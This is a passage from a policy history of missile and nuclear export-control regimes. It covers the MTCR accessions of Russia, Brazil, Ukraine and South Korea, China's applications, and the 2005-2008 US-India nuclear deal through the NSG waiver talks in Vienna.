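India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* reports that a group of 60 scientists, many of them American, replied that India could gain nothing militarily from cryogenic technology. They may well have been right about the engine. The US government may well also have been right that the rule covered it, because the threshold measures how much push an engine can deliver, regardless of how awkward the rocket would be as a weapon.

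A law that Congress passed in November 1990 required the US government to sanction foreign firms that took part in such trade. The Week suggests that Congress had countries like India in mind. Bowen instead traces the law to anger at the companies that had supplied the Condor II, and says that the administration wanted more flexibility and so opposed the law. On 11 May 1992 the State Department barred Glavkosmos and ISRO for two years from receiving licensed American exports, selling to the United States or winning US government contracts. The department said in *U.S. Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992) that it could consider lifting the sanctions if the two agencies ended the deal.

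S. Chandrashekhar, at ISRO's headquarters, had expected this. He later told the science journalist Gopal Raj that the contract clearly broke the MTCR's rules, that Moscow was in no political or economic state to withstand American pressure, and that nobody at ISRO had been willing to listen.

The sanctions did not change Russia's mind while Bush was in office. In June 1993 Bill Clinton's administration threatened more sanctions, but it also offered the prospect of billions of dollars in business, including the launch of American satellites on Russian rockets. On 15 July Russia agreed to freeze and renegotiate the sale so that India would receive engines but not the means of making them. The next day a Russian official gave India's ambassador a paper invoking force majeure, the contract clause that excuses a party when events beyond its control prevent it from performing. On 2 September Russia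 signed a memorandum promising to follow the MTCR's guidelines. It signed agreements on space and energy at the same meeting, as Pitts reported in *Agreements with Russia on MTCR, Space, Energy Discussed* (1993).

Russia gained a lot from this. It was to receive $400 million for hardware and launches for the international space station, and it could launch up to nine American satellites into geostationary orbit by 2000. Its launch prices had to stay within 7.5% of what Western companies charged (Zaborsky 1997, *U.S. Missile Nonproliferation Strategy Toward the NIS and China*). In 1996 the American and Russian governments raised the quota to between 16 and 20 launches.

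These launch agreements matter for the cartel charge because they contained prices and quotas, which the MTCR's guidelines do not. Russia's agreement was part of its reward for following the guidelines, and the United States made similar agreements with China and Ukraine. The *Moscow News* blamed the whole affair on an American aerospace lobby that wanted to protect jobs. The evidence for that is mixed. The United States opened its market to a cheap competitor, which a government that cared only about its own launch companies would hardly have done. But it opened the market only partly, and the same bargain delayed India's entry into the business.

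India was not a party to the talks that changed its contract. It eventually got seven engines without the technology, according to a minister's statement to parliament reported in The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India*. It may have received more, since Indian space scientists said they already had drawings of the engine. In Senate testimony, Speier (1997), who had helped negotiate the MTCR's guidelines, cited reports that Russia kept transferring technology for six weeks after the July agreement, by which time the transfers were 60% to 80% complete. Even so, India did not successfully fly its own cryogenic engine until January 2014.

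Russia still had to wait to join the MTCR. In 1994 the United States refused to approve its membership, partly because of concern about Russian missile-related exports to China, India and Libya. In 1995 the United States caught Russia helping Brazil to develop a space launcher, but it waived the sanctions its law required and backed Russia's application in June. The other members agreed in August. Zaborsky writes that the MTCR admitted Russia in exchange for revising the Indian engine sale. The 1994 refusal suggests that the revision was not enough by itself, but Russia could hardly have joined without it.

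American officials had more trouble with Russia after it joined the MTCR. In late 1995 guidance parts from Russian submarine missiles turned up in Jordan on their way to Iraq, and by 1997 Israeli officials were reporting Russian help for Iran's missiles. The Russian government denied involvement. Speier told the senators that the MTCR had no procedure for expelling a member, and that American law exempted exports from sanctions if a member government had approved them. By letting Russia in, the United States had therefore given up much of the leverage it had used in 1992.

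### The American entry test and Brazil's launcher

On 27 September 1993, less than a month after Russia signed its memorandum, Clinton announced a general policy on new members. In the White House's *Nonproliferation And Export Control Policy* (1993), the United States promised to support the admission of countries that accepted international non-proliferation standards, had working export controls and gave up their "offensive ballistic missile programs". It would not support space launchers in countries outside the MTCR, but would consider exports to members' peaceful space programmes case by case.

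Bertsch and Zaborsky, in *Bringing Ukraine Into the MTCR*, explain why the United States acted alone. The MTCR had clear rules for exports to outsiders but not for trade among members, and some governments were trying to join to get bigger missiles and better technology. New rules for the whole group would have needed the agreement of more than two dozen governments, whereas the United States could control admission with its veto alone.

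For countries with civilian rockets, the new terms were easier than those South Africa had heard in Cape Town. A newcomer could now keep its space launcher and import parts for it if it gave up its military missiles. Bowen compares this to the bargain that non-nuclear states accept under the NPT. Several members of Congress objected, and some critics warned that the MTCR was becoming a "missile supermarket". Like Sokolski before them, they worried that no one can draw a firm line between a launcher and a missile.

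The policy came too late for Argentina and South Africa, which had already ended their programmes, but in time for Brazil. Since 1979 Brazil had been developing a satellite launcher, the VLS, from a family of research rockets. In the 1980s the armed forces ran the space programme, and Brazilian companies used the same research rockets to design missiles, some with planned ranges of up to 1,000 km. MTCR members responded by cutting off technology, and by the early 1990s work on the VLS had almost stopped, mainly because it lacked a guidance system.

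Brazil then met the American conditions one at a time. In February 1994 it put a civilian agency in charge of its space activities and said it would follow the MTCR's guidelines. In August 1995 President Fernando Henrique Cardoso declared that Brazil neither had nor intended to make long-range missiles for weapons of mass destruction. Brazil's Senate passed an export control law on 5 October, and the MTCR's members voted Brazil in on 11 October. According to Bowen's *Brazil's Accession to the MTCR* (1996), they did so on condition that Brazil had ended one series of missiles, the SS-300, SS-600 and SS-1000. The United States had already helped by not imposing sanctions on Brazil for the technology it received from Russia.

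Brazil did not have to give up much. Argentina had cancelled the Condor II, which removed one of the main reasons for Brazil's missiles, and Brazil hoped for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. In return it could import rocket technology and had a better chance of renting out its launch site at Alcântara, close to the equator. The VLS still never reached orbit. Launches failed in 1997 and 1999, and a third rocket exploded on the ground in 2003, killing 21 people.

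Brazil also set a precedent in the NSG, which it joined in 1996 while still outside the NPT. Cardoso sent the treaty to the Brazilian congress only in June 1997, as Arms Control Today reported in *Brazil to Consider Joining the NPT*. The NSG's members have therefore not always insisted on the NPT itself, though the precedent is of limited use to India, since Brazil had renounced nuclear weapons, joined Latin America's regional treaty against them and put all its nuclear material under safeguards.

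### Ukraine and South Korea

Ukraine inherited one of the world's largest missile factories from the Soviet Union, along with more than 100 Scud missiles, which have a range of about 300 km. It promised the United States in 1994 that it would follow the MTCR's guidelines, and it agreed to eliminate the intercontinental missiles on its territory. But it refused to give up the Scuds or the right to build new missiles with ranges of 300 to 500 km. A separate treaty already barred it from building longer-range ground-launched missiles.

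The Ukrainian government argued that the MTCR was about exports and had nothing to do with disarmament. It also complained of discrimination, pointing out correctly that the United States did not ask Russia to give up its missiles. The American test exempted the five nuclear-weapon states, and Russia had in any case signed its memorandum before the test existed. One Ukrainian diplomat asked whether the Americans would want the machine guns next. Bertsch and Zaborsky thought Washington was unlikely to make an exception for anyone else.

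In March 1998 the United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Ukraine and agreed to support its entry into the MTCR. *U.S., Ukraine Sign Nuclear Accord, Agree on MTCR Accession* (Diamond, 1998) describes the terms. Ukraine could keep its Scuds until they wore out, and it did not have to renounce short-range missiles in future. In return it ended its nuclear trade with Iran, which meant giving up the sale of a $45 million turbine for the reactor that Russia was building at Bushehr. Ukraine joined the MTCR later that year.

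Ukraine had therefore gained its seat in a missile group by making a concession about a nuclear reactor. It also gave up little. President Leonid Kuchma expected dozens of satellite launches worth at least $40 million each, so two of them would earn more than the turbine. He also said Russia could easily build the turbine itself. The United States evidently cared more about isolating Iran, which Ukraine could help with, than about Ukraine's ageing Scuds.

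South Korea's case was stranger, because joining allowed it to build longer-range missiles. In 1979 it had promised the United States not to develop missiles with a range above 180 km, in return for American parts and technology. It wanted to replace this limit with the MTCR's 300 km threshold and to drop a 1991 pledge not to acquire space launchers. The Americans wanted a full view of South Korea's missile programme and worried about how China, Japan and North Korea would react.

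The talks lasted five years. On 17 January 2001 South Korea announced new guidelines that allowed it missiles up to that threshold, and the United States declared its support the same day, according to Wagner's *S. Korea, U.S. Agree on Missile Guidelines, MTCR Membership* (2001). The MTCR's members admitted South Korea on 26 March. The two governments raised the new ceiling in 2012, and the United States abolished the limits in 2021.

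### China's two applications in 2004

The NSG admitted China in May 2004. The MTCR's members met in Seoul that October but did not agree to admit China, and according to Spector its application was still under review in 2018.

China was a strong candidate for the NSG. It joined the NPT in 1992 as a nuclear-weapon state, so members did not have to argue about the treaty or about full-scope safeguards in China itself. In 1997 it agreed to end its nuclear dealings with Iran after finishing two minor projects. Members also had a practical reason to want China inside, because it did not require full-scope safeguards from its customers and committed to requiring them when it joined. The United States supported its application.

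China's record on missiles was worse. It had promised to halt missile exports in 1992, 1994, 1998 and 2000, and in August 2002 it published a control list much like the MTCR's, but Chinese firms kept selling missile technology. The United States imposed sanctions on one company in May 2003 for sales to Iran, and on another in September 2004, a month before the Seoul meeting. American officials have generally blamed such sales on weak enforcement and have hesitated to call them government policy. That explanation did little to help China, because enforcement is one of the factors the MTCR considers when it assesses applicants.

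The American test exempted China's own missiles, so they were not the obstacle. The United States had not always opposed China's joining, and in 1994 the Clinton administration signalled that it would promote China's eventual membership. China was complaining at the time that the MTCR covered the missiles it sold but not the fighter aircraft that the United States sold. Talks stopped in May 1999, when NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, according to Carnegie Moscow Center's *Global Control System Too Comprehensive* (2001).

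Russia had joined the MTCR with a record rather like China's. One difference is that in 1993 Russia had a particular sale to give up, which the United States badly wanted to stop, whereas China's problem was a stream of sales by many firms that its government could not or would not control. The experience with Russia may also have made members more cautious, although the reported reasons for not admitting China concern only China's conduct.

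### Price and reward

The United States backed every successful application in this table.

| State | Entry | Price | What it kept | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | MTCR, 1993 | Condor II | No large rocket | Private investment, older US fighter jets |
| South Africa | MTCR, 1995 | Its missile and space launcher | No large rocket | Better access to loans and dual-use goods |
| Russia | MTCR, August 1995 | Transfer of engine technology to India | All its missiles and launchers | Space station work and a quota of satellite launches |
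| Brazil | MTCR, October 1995 | SS missile series | VLS space launcher | Eligibility to import rocket technology |
| Ukraine | MTCR, 1998 | Nuclear trade with Iran | Scuds and the right to build short-range missiles | US nuclear cooperation, easier entry to the launch market |
| South Korea | MTCR, March 2001 | A ceiling of 300 km, later lifted | Its shorter-range missiles | A range limit raised from 180 km |
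| China | NSG, May 2004 | A promise to require full-scope safeguards from buyers | Its nuclear arsenal | A seat and a veto |
| China | MTCR, not admitted | Repeated export pledges and a control list | Its missile arsenal | No seat |

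## 2005 to mid-2008: the bargain between India and the United States

India tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. It remained outside the NPT, and the NSG's 1992 rule still prevented it from buying most foreign reactors and fuel. Its civil nuclear programme was small. In 2006 it had 15 working reactors totalling 3.04 gigawatts, about a twentieth of France's capacity, and they produced 2.8% of India's electricity. India was also short of uranium. *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (Kerr 2008), a report for the US Congress, notes that India had reportedly cut the output of its reactors for lack of fuel.

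Much of what India asked for from 2005 to 2008 was protection against another cutoff of reactor fuel. American firms had built two reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai, and a 1963 agreement guaranteed their fuel. After India's 1974 nuclear test, Congress passed a law requiring full-scope safeguards, and American shipments ended after 1980. India then bought fuel from France, China and Russia, until other NSG members got Russia to stop in 2004.

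India could still bargain hard. If the talks failed, its prospects for electricity would be poor, but its security would be bearable because it would keep its nuclear weapons and go on making more. It was also planning for economic growth of 8% a year, and foreign reactor builders wanted a share of its market.

### What the United States wanted

President George W. Bush's administration had been considering a strategic partnership with India since 2001. According to Boese's *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal Advances*, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice went to New Delhi with the idea of a nuclear opening in the spring of 2005. Nicholas Burns, who led the American negotiators, later told senators that India had made nuclear trade "the central issue" in the new partnership.

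The administration spoke mostly of democracy, energy and shared interests. One witness at a House hearing more bluntly presented India as a hedge against a rising China. The United States also stood to gain commercially. Burns expected American companies to do well in India's reactor market and predicted much closer defence ties, at a time when the United States was offering India fighter jets.

Some members of Congress supported the aim of the deal but objected to its method. Representative Jim Leach suggested that the United States could instead have backed India for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, a generous gesture that would not have supplied India with uranium.

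### The promises of July 2005

Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced the bargain in Washington on 18 July 2005. In the White House's *Joint Statement Between President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (2005), Bush said that India, as "a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology", should have the same benefits as other such states. He promised to ask Congress to change American law, to work with allies to "adjust international regimes", and to encourage other suppliers to consider refuelling Tarapur.

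The wording avoided the NPT's term "nuclear-weapon state". But a year later Singh told India's parliament that the country would be "very much on par" with the five recognised nuclear-weapon states in important respects, because it would not be subject to full-scope safeguards or any limits on its weapons work.

India made seven main promises in return. The table compares each with what India was already doing.

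| India's promise | Its position before July 2005 | What the promise added |
|---|---|---|
| Separate civil from military facilities and declare the civil ones to the IAEA | It ran a single, mixed programme | A public list of civil facilities |
| Put the civil facilities under safeguards | Six power reactors were under safeguards or due for them | Eight more power reactors and some fuel plants |
| Sign an additional protocol for civil facilities | It had none | More information and access for inspectors at civil sites |
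| Continue its moratorium on nuclear tests | It had not tested since 1998 | A pledge to another government |
| Work for a treaty to end production of nuclear material for weapons | It supported talks and kept producing | Little until such a treaty existed |
| Refuse enrichment and reprocessing technology to states without it | It said it already did | A written undertaking |
| Tighten export law and adhere to NSG and MTCR rules | It had passed an export law in May 2005 | Formal adherence |

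Most of what India promised was not new. Its embassy in Washington described everything except the safeguards commitments as a restatement of existing policy. Robert Einhorn, an American critic of the terms, told a House committee much the same. Bano points out that the Security Council's 2004 resolution already obliged India to have effective export control laws.

Restating an existing policy can still be useful if the policy becomes harder to abandon. Before the deal, India had little nuclear trade to lose by conducting a nuclear test. Once it depended on imported fuel, a test could lead suppliers to cut off that fuel and force reactors to shut down. The additional protocol added less in India than it would elsewhere, because inspectors would not see India's openly acknowledged weapons programme.

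### Fourteen reactors out of 22

The most substantial promise was to separate civil from military facilities, and the joint statement left the details open. The two governments settled them in March 2006, when Bush visited New Delhi, and Singh gave parliament the full text in May. The Government of India's *India's final Nuclear Separation Plan* (2007) lists 14 reactors for safeguards, out of 22 that were running or under construction. Of the 14, four already had safeguards and Russia was building two more at Kudankulam. India would open the other eight, all Indian-built reactors of 220 megawatts each, to inspectors in stages between 2007 and 2014.

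The plan puts the share of capacity under safeguards at 19% before the deal and 65% by 2014. Only part of that rise came from the bargain. Rediff's *N-separation plan tabled in Parliament* (2006) names the eight reactors that India kept out: two of 540 megawatts at Tarapur, and four at Kaiga and two at Kalpakkam of 220 megawatts each. Together they come to

2 × 540 + 6 × 220 = 2,400 megawatts.

If that is the remaining 35%, the total is about 6,900 megawatts. The eight newly offered reactors account for 1,760 megawatts, or 26%. Most of the rest of the increase came from Kudankulam, which was due for safeguards anyway. The deal therefore raised the share under safeguards to 65%, from the roughly 39% it would have reached otherwise.

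India also kept its enrichment plants, most of its reprocessing, three heavy water plants and the research reactor Dhruva outside safeguards. It promised that in 2010 it would close CIRUS, the reactor that had made the plutonium for the 1974 test, but it did not agree to let inspectors in before then.

India also kept its fast breeder programme outside international safeguards. A fast breeder can produce more nuclear fuel than it burns, including plutonium, which can also be used in bombs. India had a small test breeder at Kalpakkam and was building a 500-megawatt prototype there. It said it excluded both because the technology was still at the research stage. This is plausible, since breeders were the second stage of a long-standing plan for civil power. But the exclusion also left India free to use the plutonium for weapons.

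India alone decided which facilities were civil, and it would do the same for each future reactor. It could leave a plant that did no military work off the civil list if the site had strategic importance. The excluded power reactors would keep supplying the public grid. P. R. Chari, an Indian analyst, wrote in *Parsing the Separation Plan* (2006) that India's negotiators had "good reason to exult".

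### Congress writes its own terms

The full-scope safeguards requirement that had cut off Tarapur was still in the US Atomic Energy Act, so Bush needed Congress to make an exception. The House passed its bill by 359 votes to 68 in July 2006, and the Senate passed its version by 85 to 12 in November. Bush signed the final bill on 18 December.

The U.S. Congress' *Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy Cooperation Act of 2006* lets the president waive the safeguards requirement for India once seven conditions are met. Six of them hold India to its promises on separation, permanent safeguards, the additional protocol, the treaty on weapons material, enrichment and reprocessing, and export controls. The seventh requires the NSG to decide "by consensus" to permit supply to India, which in effect gave each of the group's other members a veto over American nuclear trade with India.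 Any waiver ends if India tests a nuclear device.

The Act makes it American policy to secure India's "full and active participation" in efforts to contain Iran's nuclear programme. The Senate had wanted to make this a condition of the waiver, but the final text only requires the president to report on it.

Support on Iran became part of what the United States expected from India in return for the deal, although the nuclear promises of July 2005 did not mention Iran. In September 2005 India voted with the United States at the IAEA to find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, while most of the Non-Aligned Movement abstained. The following January the American ambassador, David Mulford, said publicly that the deal would fail in Congress unless India supported the United States on Iran again. India voted with the United States again on 4 February 2006, when the IAEA's board reported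 Iran to the Security Council.

India explained its first vote differently, saying it felt bound to support the resolution after persuading the European governments to drop an immediate referral. In September 2006 it also joined a Non-Aligned Movement statement that defended Iran's right to choose its own fuel policy. India may not have voted purely to secure the deal with the United States, but after Mulford's remark it almost certainly knew that voting the other way would put the deal at risk.

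### What the 123 agreement settled

American law also required a treaty-like bilateral agreement, called a 123 agreement after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that calls for it. The two sides finished it on 27 July 2007 after more than a year of talks. The U.S. Department of State's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007) sets a term of 40 years and provides that the agreement shall not interfere with either country's military nuclear facilities.

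The negotiators argued longest over testing, fuel and reprocessing. American agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states normally provide for an end to cooperation if the partner tests a nuclear device. The agreement with India does not contain the word "test". Either side may end it on a year's notice and may then demand its material and equipment back, but it must first hold consultations and pay fair market value. Singh correctly told parliament that India's right to test was unaffected, and Burns, also correctly, said that if India did test, the president would have the right under American law to end the agreement.

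The United States promised to support an Indian fuel reserve large enough to guard against disruption "over the lifetime of India's reactors". If supplies failed anyway, the two countries would convene a group of friendly suppliers, such as Russia, France and the United Kingdom, to restore them.

This is hard to reconcile with the Hyde Act, which makes it American policy to try to stop other NSG members from supplying a country once the United States has cut off that country under US law. The agreement's promise has no exception for a cutoff that follows an Indian nuclear test. Congress had said it intended fuel assurances to cover market failures, not the results of India's own actions. But when Bush signed the Act, he said he was not adopting its policy statements as his foreign policy.

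The United States also agreed in principle to let India reprocess American-supplied fuel. Only two other partners, Japan and the European nuclear community Euratom, had such consent in advance. Before it could reprocess the fuel, India would have to build a new plant under safeguards and agree on procedures with the United States.

Boese concluded that the agreement leaned towards India's opening positions. But the Indian commentator Brahma Chellaney (2007), in *Text of U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Accord Released*, objected that the United States could end cooperation at will, that the fuel promise was subject to that right, and that the right to reprocess was uncertain. These objections describe the text fairly, though India could also end the agreement, and the American negotiators could not have waived the requirements of the Atomic Energy Act.

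### The arguments over the deal

Supporters argued that three decades of refusing nuclear trade had neither disarmed India nor stopped it from building more weapons. India was not going to join the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so they saw the realistic choice as one between inspectors at 14 reactors and at six. They added that India had mostly kept its technology to itself, although the United States had sanctioned a few Indian firms and scientists over dealings with Iran. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, favoured bringing more of India's plants under safeguards and thought the deal gave India no new legal status.

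Many American supporters cared more about the partnership with India than about the nuclear details. In *U.S. Nuclear Agreement with India*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Spring and Curtis (2007) called the agreement acceptable in exchange for a major strategic gain.

The critics' best argument concerned the deal's effect on other states. Those states had given up nuclear weapons and accepted full-scope safeguards partly in return for civil nuclear trade, and India would now get the trade while keeping its weapons. In 1995 and 2000, NPT members had endorsed the rule that India wanted lifted. If suppliers waived it for a country that the United States wanted as a friend, those members would have less reason to accept further limits themselves. China might also use the precedent to justify sales to Pakistan, which was asking for similar treatment by July 2008.

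Critics also thought the United States had asked for too little. Four of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states had formally stopped making material for weapons. American negotiators encouraged India to do the same but did not insist, and Singh told parliament in August 2006 that India would not accept a moratorium.

That refusal matters because imported fuel for the safeguarded reactors would free India's own uranium for the military ones. Without imports, each tonne India used in a civil reactor left one less for making plutonium for bombs. In *The Times of India* in December 2005, K. Subrahmanyam, a leading Indian strategist, advised the country to class as many reactors as possible as civil, run them on imported fuel and save its own uranium for weapons.

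Rice answered that India had about 50,000 tonnes of uranium in reserve and needed only a very small part of it for weapons. Ashley Tellis, who had helped negotiate parts of the deal, argued that the shortages were temporary and that India was not trying to build as many weapons as it could. However, India was having trouble turning its uranium into fuel, and unmined reserves could not relieve an immediate shortage. Kerr adds that if weapons need so little uranium, imports would free a large amount of domestic uranium relative to that need.

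The supporters may have been right about India's intentions, but the critics were right that the deal would let India import fuel under safeguards and keep its own uranium for weapons. A history of the NPT published in 1969 had already pointed out this possibility, and the 1992 rule had later blocked it.

### The confidence vote and the inspection agreement

In India, parties on both the right and the left objected to the deal. The Bharatiya Janata Party, which had been in government when India and the United States put civil nuclear cooperation on their agenda in 2004, said the deal would constrain India's weapons. The Left Front, made up of the communist parties and their allies, said it would draw India into an alliance with the United States. An Indian government can conclude international agreements without a vote in parliament, but Singh's coalition depended on the Left Front for its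 majority.

The Left Front allowed talks with the IAEA to begin in November 2007, on the understanding that a joint committee would see the resulting text before it went to the agency's board. The government never showed it to the committee. On 9 July 2008 the IAEA circulated the text to the board at India's request, and four Left Front parties withdrew their support for Singh's government the same day. The government survived a confidence vote on 22 July.

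The government's narrow survival also helped India abroad. *India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) Membership* (Bano 2013) quotes an Indian official who said after the vote that Singh had "absolutely no wiggle room" and that India might walk away if the NSG imposed conditions. This warning is more credible from a government that has nearly fallen over a deal than from one with a safe majority.

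The IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009) lets India decide by its "sole determination" which facilities to offer for inspection. The preamble makes access to foreign fuel an "essential basis" of India's consent and says that India may take "corrective measures" if supplies fail. India never defined these measures. Anil Kakodkar, who chaired its Atomic Energy Commission, called them "unspecified sovereign actions". Critics feared that they might include withdrawing a reactor from safeguards, although the Hyde Act and the 123 agreement both required safeguards in perpetuity.

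Chellaney (2008), in *India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement Fact Sheet*, again objected from the Indian side, complaining that no other nuclear power had put its whole civil programme under permanent inspection. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states can indeed take facilities off their safeguards lists. The Bush administration had ruled out such an arrangement for India in 2005, so India accepted stricter terms than theirs on this point, although it decided which of its facilities counted as civil.

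The IAEA's board approved India's safeguards agreement by consensus on 1 August. India had still not formally adhered to the NSG's guidelines, because it was reluctant to be bound by rules that the members could change without it. The Hyde Act required both India's adherence and the NSG's consent before Bush could use his waiver and ask Congress to approve the 123 agreement.

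## August and September 2008: how the waiver was agreed in Vienna

On 6 August 2008 the United States gave Germany, which chaired the NSG that year, a draft decision that would exempt India from the full-scope safeguards rule. Any of the group's 45 members could block the decision. Up to 20 wanted to attach conditions, above all an end to supplies if India tested another weapon. On 6 September all 45 accepted a text without that condition.

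The drafts and the final text are public, but the meetings were confidential. Most accounts of them come from diplomats who spoke anonymously, many of them to Siddharth Varadarajan, who covered the negotiations for the Indian newspaper *The Hindu*. The diplomats had positions to defend, and they contradicted one another about China's part in the talks.

### The first draft fails

The American draft listed the promises India had made since 2005 and then, "in view of the above", allowed members to sell to India's safeguarded civil plants. Kimball (2008), in *U.S. Proposal for India-Specific Exemption from Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines*, compared it with a draft the United States had shown the group in March 2006. The earlier version let a government sell only while it was satisfied that India was keeping its promises. The new draft dropped this condition and asked members only to keep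 consulting one another.

The draft also referred to the "participation of India in the decisions" on future changes to the guidelines. Daryl Kimball, who ran the Arms Control Association and opposed the whole deal, thought this would in effect give India a veto. That was an overstatement, since the only procedure in the draft was for the chair to collect comments from India and other adherents. But the wording was odd for a country outside the group.

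Some diplomats doubted that Washington expected the draft to pass. "There are no conditions," one complained in remarks that the blog Arms Control Wonk (2008) reproduced.

New Zealand had already decided what it wanted. On 20 August its disarmament minister, Phil Goff, gave the American ambassador five conditions, which the US Embassy in Wellington's *New Zealand has Conditions for Us-India Deal* (2008), a confidential cable, passed on to Washington:

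- every NSG member should be bound by the sanctions that American law imposed if India tested;
- India should have an additional protocol before it received supplies;
- members should restrict transfers of enrichment and reprocessing (ENR) technology;
- the group should review the exemption, perhaps every two years;
- if India ended its safeguards agreement, it should return fuel and equipment to all its suppliers.

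Goff said that New Zealand supported the American aims but suspected that France and Russia might put commerce first. An official in Wellington added that a visiting Indian delegation had heard the same five points and had not balked at any of them.

The group met in Vienna on 21 and 22 August, and members proposed more than 50 amendments. *Nuclear suppliers propose terms for US-India deal*, a Reuters report in Dawn, quotes a European diplomat as saying that there were proposals on "practically every paragraph". Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland coordinated their amendments and opened with a joint statement, which Varadarajan (2008) published in *NSG statement by the 'Gang of Six'*. The six said that their amendments drew on Security Council resolutions, existing supply agreements and members' own laws. The mention of members' own laws was aimed at the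 United States, because the Hyde Act already contained much of what the six were asking for.

The six concentrated on three demands: an end to trade if India tested, no ENR transfers, and a periodic review of India's conduct. None had the whole group's support. According to a diplomat quoted in *Conditions mooted for Indian nuclear waiver* (Varadarajan 2008), some members wanted trade to stop at once after a test, while others wanted only a clearer procedure for consultation. Members had argued for years about tightening the ENR rules for all buyers, so some suggested leaving ENR out of the waiver until they had settled that. Some governments preferred to judge India's record for themselves instead of having a periodic review.

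The six asked for less than they could have. Goff said that New Zealand's proposals did not require India to join the NPT or the treaty banning nuclear tests, as the Indian research institute IDSA noted. A western European diplomat said that none of the objecting countries opposed an exemption as such. This made the American task much easier, since the six were bargaining only over terms. The meeting ended with a one-sentence press statement that members had "exchanged views in a constructive manner".

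### Two weeks of redrafting

The next day, India's external affairs minister, Pranab Mukherjee, said that India would accept no "prescriptive conditionalities" (Borah 2008, *India won't accept prescriptive conditionalities*). The foreign secretary, Shivshankar Menon, left for Washington to work on the text.

On 28 August David Mulford, the American ambassador in New Delhi, met envoys of the six. Diplomats described the meeting to Reuters, and their account appears in Dawn's *NSG ‘hawks’ deal blow to India-US agreement* (2008). They said Mulford told the envoys that there would be no waiver if they insisted on "the gold standard of non-proliferation", because Singh's shaky coalition could not accept major conditions, and urged them to make a strategic and political choice instead.

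The six had reason to believe that India might walk away. In July its commerce minister, Kamal Nath, had rejected American proposals at world trade talks in Geneva, and a senior Indian official in Vienna later spoke of doing "a Kamal Nath" if the nuclear talks got out of hand. But Goff was also New Zealand's trade negotiator, and the American embassy thought that his frustration with India in the trade talks had made him tougher on the nuclear question.

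The United States and India produced a second draft at the end of August. The waiver was now "based on" India's commitments. Members would tell one another what they transferred to India, and a member could ask for consultations under paragraph 16 of the group's guidelines. That paragraph applies when a supplier thinks a buyer has broken its undertakings, for example by exploding a nuclear device. The suppliers consult, establish what has happened, and "should agree on an appropriate response", which may include ending supplies.

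Kimball (2008) pointed out in *Revised U.S. Proposal for India-Specific Exemption from Nuclear Suppliers Group* that citing Paragraph 16 gave members no new power, because it was already in force. In *NSG meets again, amidst rumblings of uncertainty* (Varadarajan, 2008), a critic inside the group said that more consultation was not enough, because members would have to agree on a response by consensus and so would probably do nothing. The report also describes an attempt to put the critics' concerns into a separate statement by the chair. A version circulated, but one diplomat said India had it withdrawn. The critics did not want it either, since they were asking for a single, unambiguous text.

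On 2 September Howard Berman, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released answers that the State Department had asked him to keep private. They made clear that American promises of fuel would not protect India from the consequences of a nuclear test. Two days later New Zealand and Ireland asked why the NSG should settle for less than the United States demanded for itself, which was hard to answer on the merits.

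### Why Russia and France opposed an automatic cutoff

The second round opened on Thursday 4 September. The United States met the six late into that night but did not change their position on the main points. In *Last-ditch talks on to avert NSG dead-end* (Varadarajan 2008), a diplomat from one of the six called an automatic end to supplies after a test "our absolute bottom line from the beginning". The six wanted the exemption to lapse if India abandoned the commitments on which it rested, but they did not need the text to include the word "test".

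India rejected this, but the same diplomat said that the big suppliers, such as Russia and France, opposed it even more. According to Varadarajan's later account, they did not want a committee to force such a decision on them. They also had business at stake, since Russia had negotiated an agreement to build four more reactors in India and France hoped to build six (Srivastava 2008, *NSG Waiver for India*). If India tested a nuclear weapon, American law would require the United States to stop selling unless the president intervened. Without an NSG rule, Russia and France could keep selling after the United States stopped.

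The consensus rule explains why governments fought so hard over this point. Any member could block the waiver and keep the ban on selling reactors to India, but once the waiver was granted, it would take only one member to block a cutoff. An automatic clause would have restored the ban as soon as India tested, without anyone's agreement. Under paragraph 16, the six would have to persuade Russia and France to agree to a cutoff after a test, when reactors might be half built.

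### The Mukherjee statement

Germany had been urging India for at least a month to state its non-proliferation policy publicly. India was wary of anything that looked like a condition, so it first wrote instead to the German foreign minister, Frank-Walter Steinmeier. German officials liked the letter and suggested sending something similar to all 45 members. Varadarajan (2008) reports this in *Thirty words that saved the day*, drawing on German and Indian officials.

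Mukherjee issued the statement on Friday 5 September. *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India on the Civil Nuclear Initiative* (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2008) commits India to "a voluntary, unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing", repeats its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, promises that India will not be a source of enrichment and reprocessing (ENR) technology for others, and says that India is working towards an additional protocol. Hardly any of this was new, but it gave governments that were looking for a reason to agree one that came from India itself. A European diplomat called the statement's circulation the turning point of the meeting.

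The six welcomed the statement but said that a voluntary declaration was worth less than agreed NSG text. Norway, the Netherlands and others then proposed mentioning the statement in the opening words of paragraph 3, where the draft moved from India's commitments to what members could sell. After some haggling, those words based the waiver on India's commitments and actions "as reiterated by India on September 5, 2008", followed by "and without prejudice to national positions thereon".

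The six could now argue that the moratorium was part of the basis for the waiver, so the waiver should end if the moratorium did. India could argue that it had promised nothing new. The wording did not attach the statement to the waiver, and India could presumably end a moratorium it had adopted voluntarily. Indian officials also saw some use in the reference to the statement, because the statement called for the elimination of nuclear weapons by a fixed date. If a member accused India of breaking its commitments, India could ask why that member was not supporting Indian disarmament proposals at the UN.

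The phrase about national positions came from Argentina and Brazil, which were mainly concerned with keeping their own access to enrichment and reprocessing (ENR) technology. The draft listed India's refusal to export this technology among the non-proliferation commitments that members were noting, and the two countries did not want to endorse the idea that withholding it counts as non-proliferation. Indian officials were pleased with the phrase because they thought it weakened the link between India's commitments and the waiver.

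### Friday night and Saturday morning

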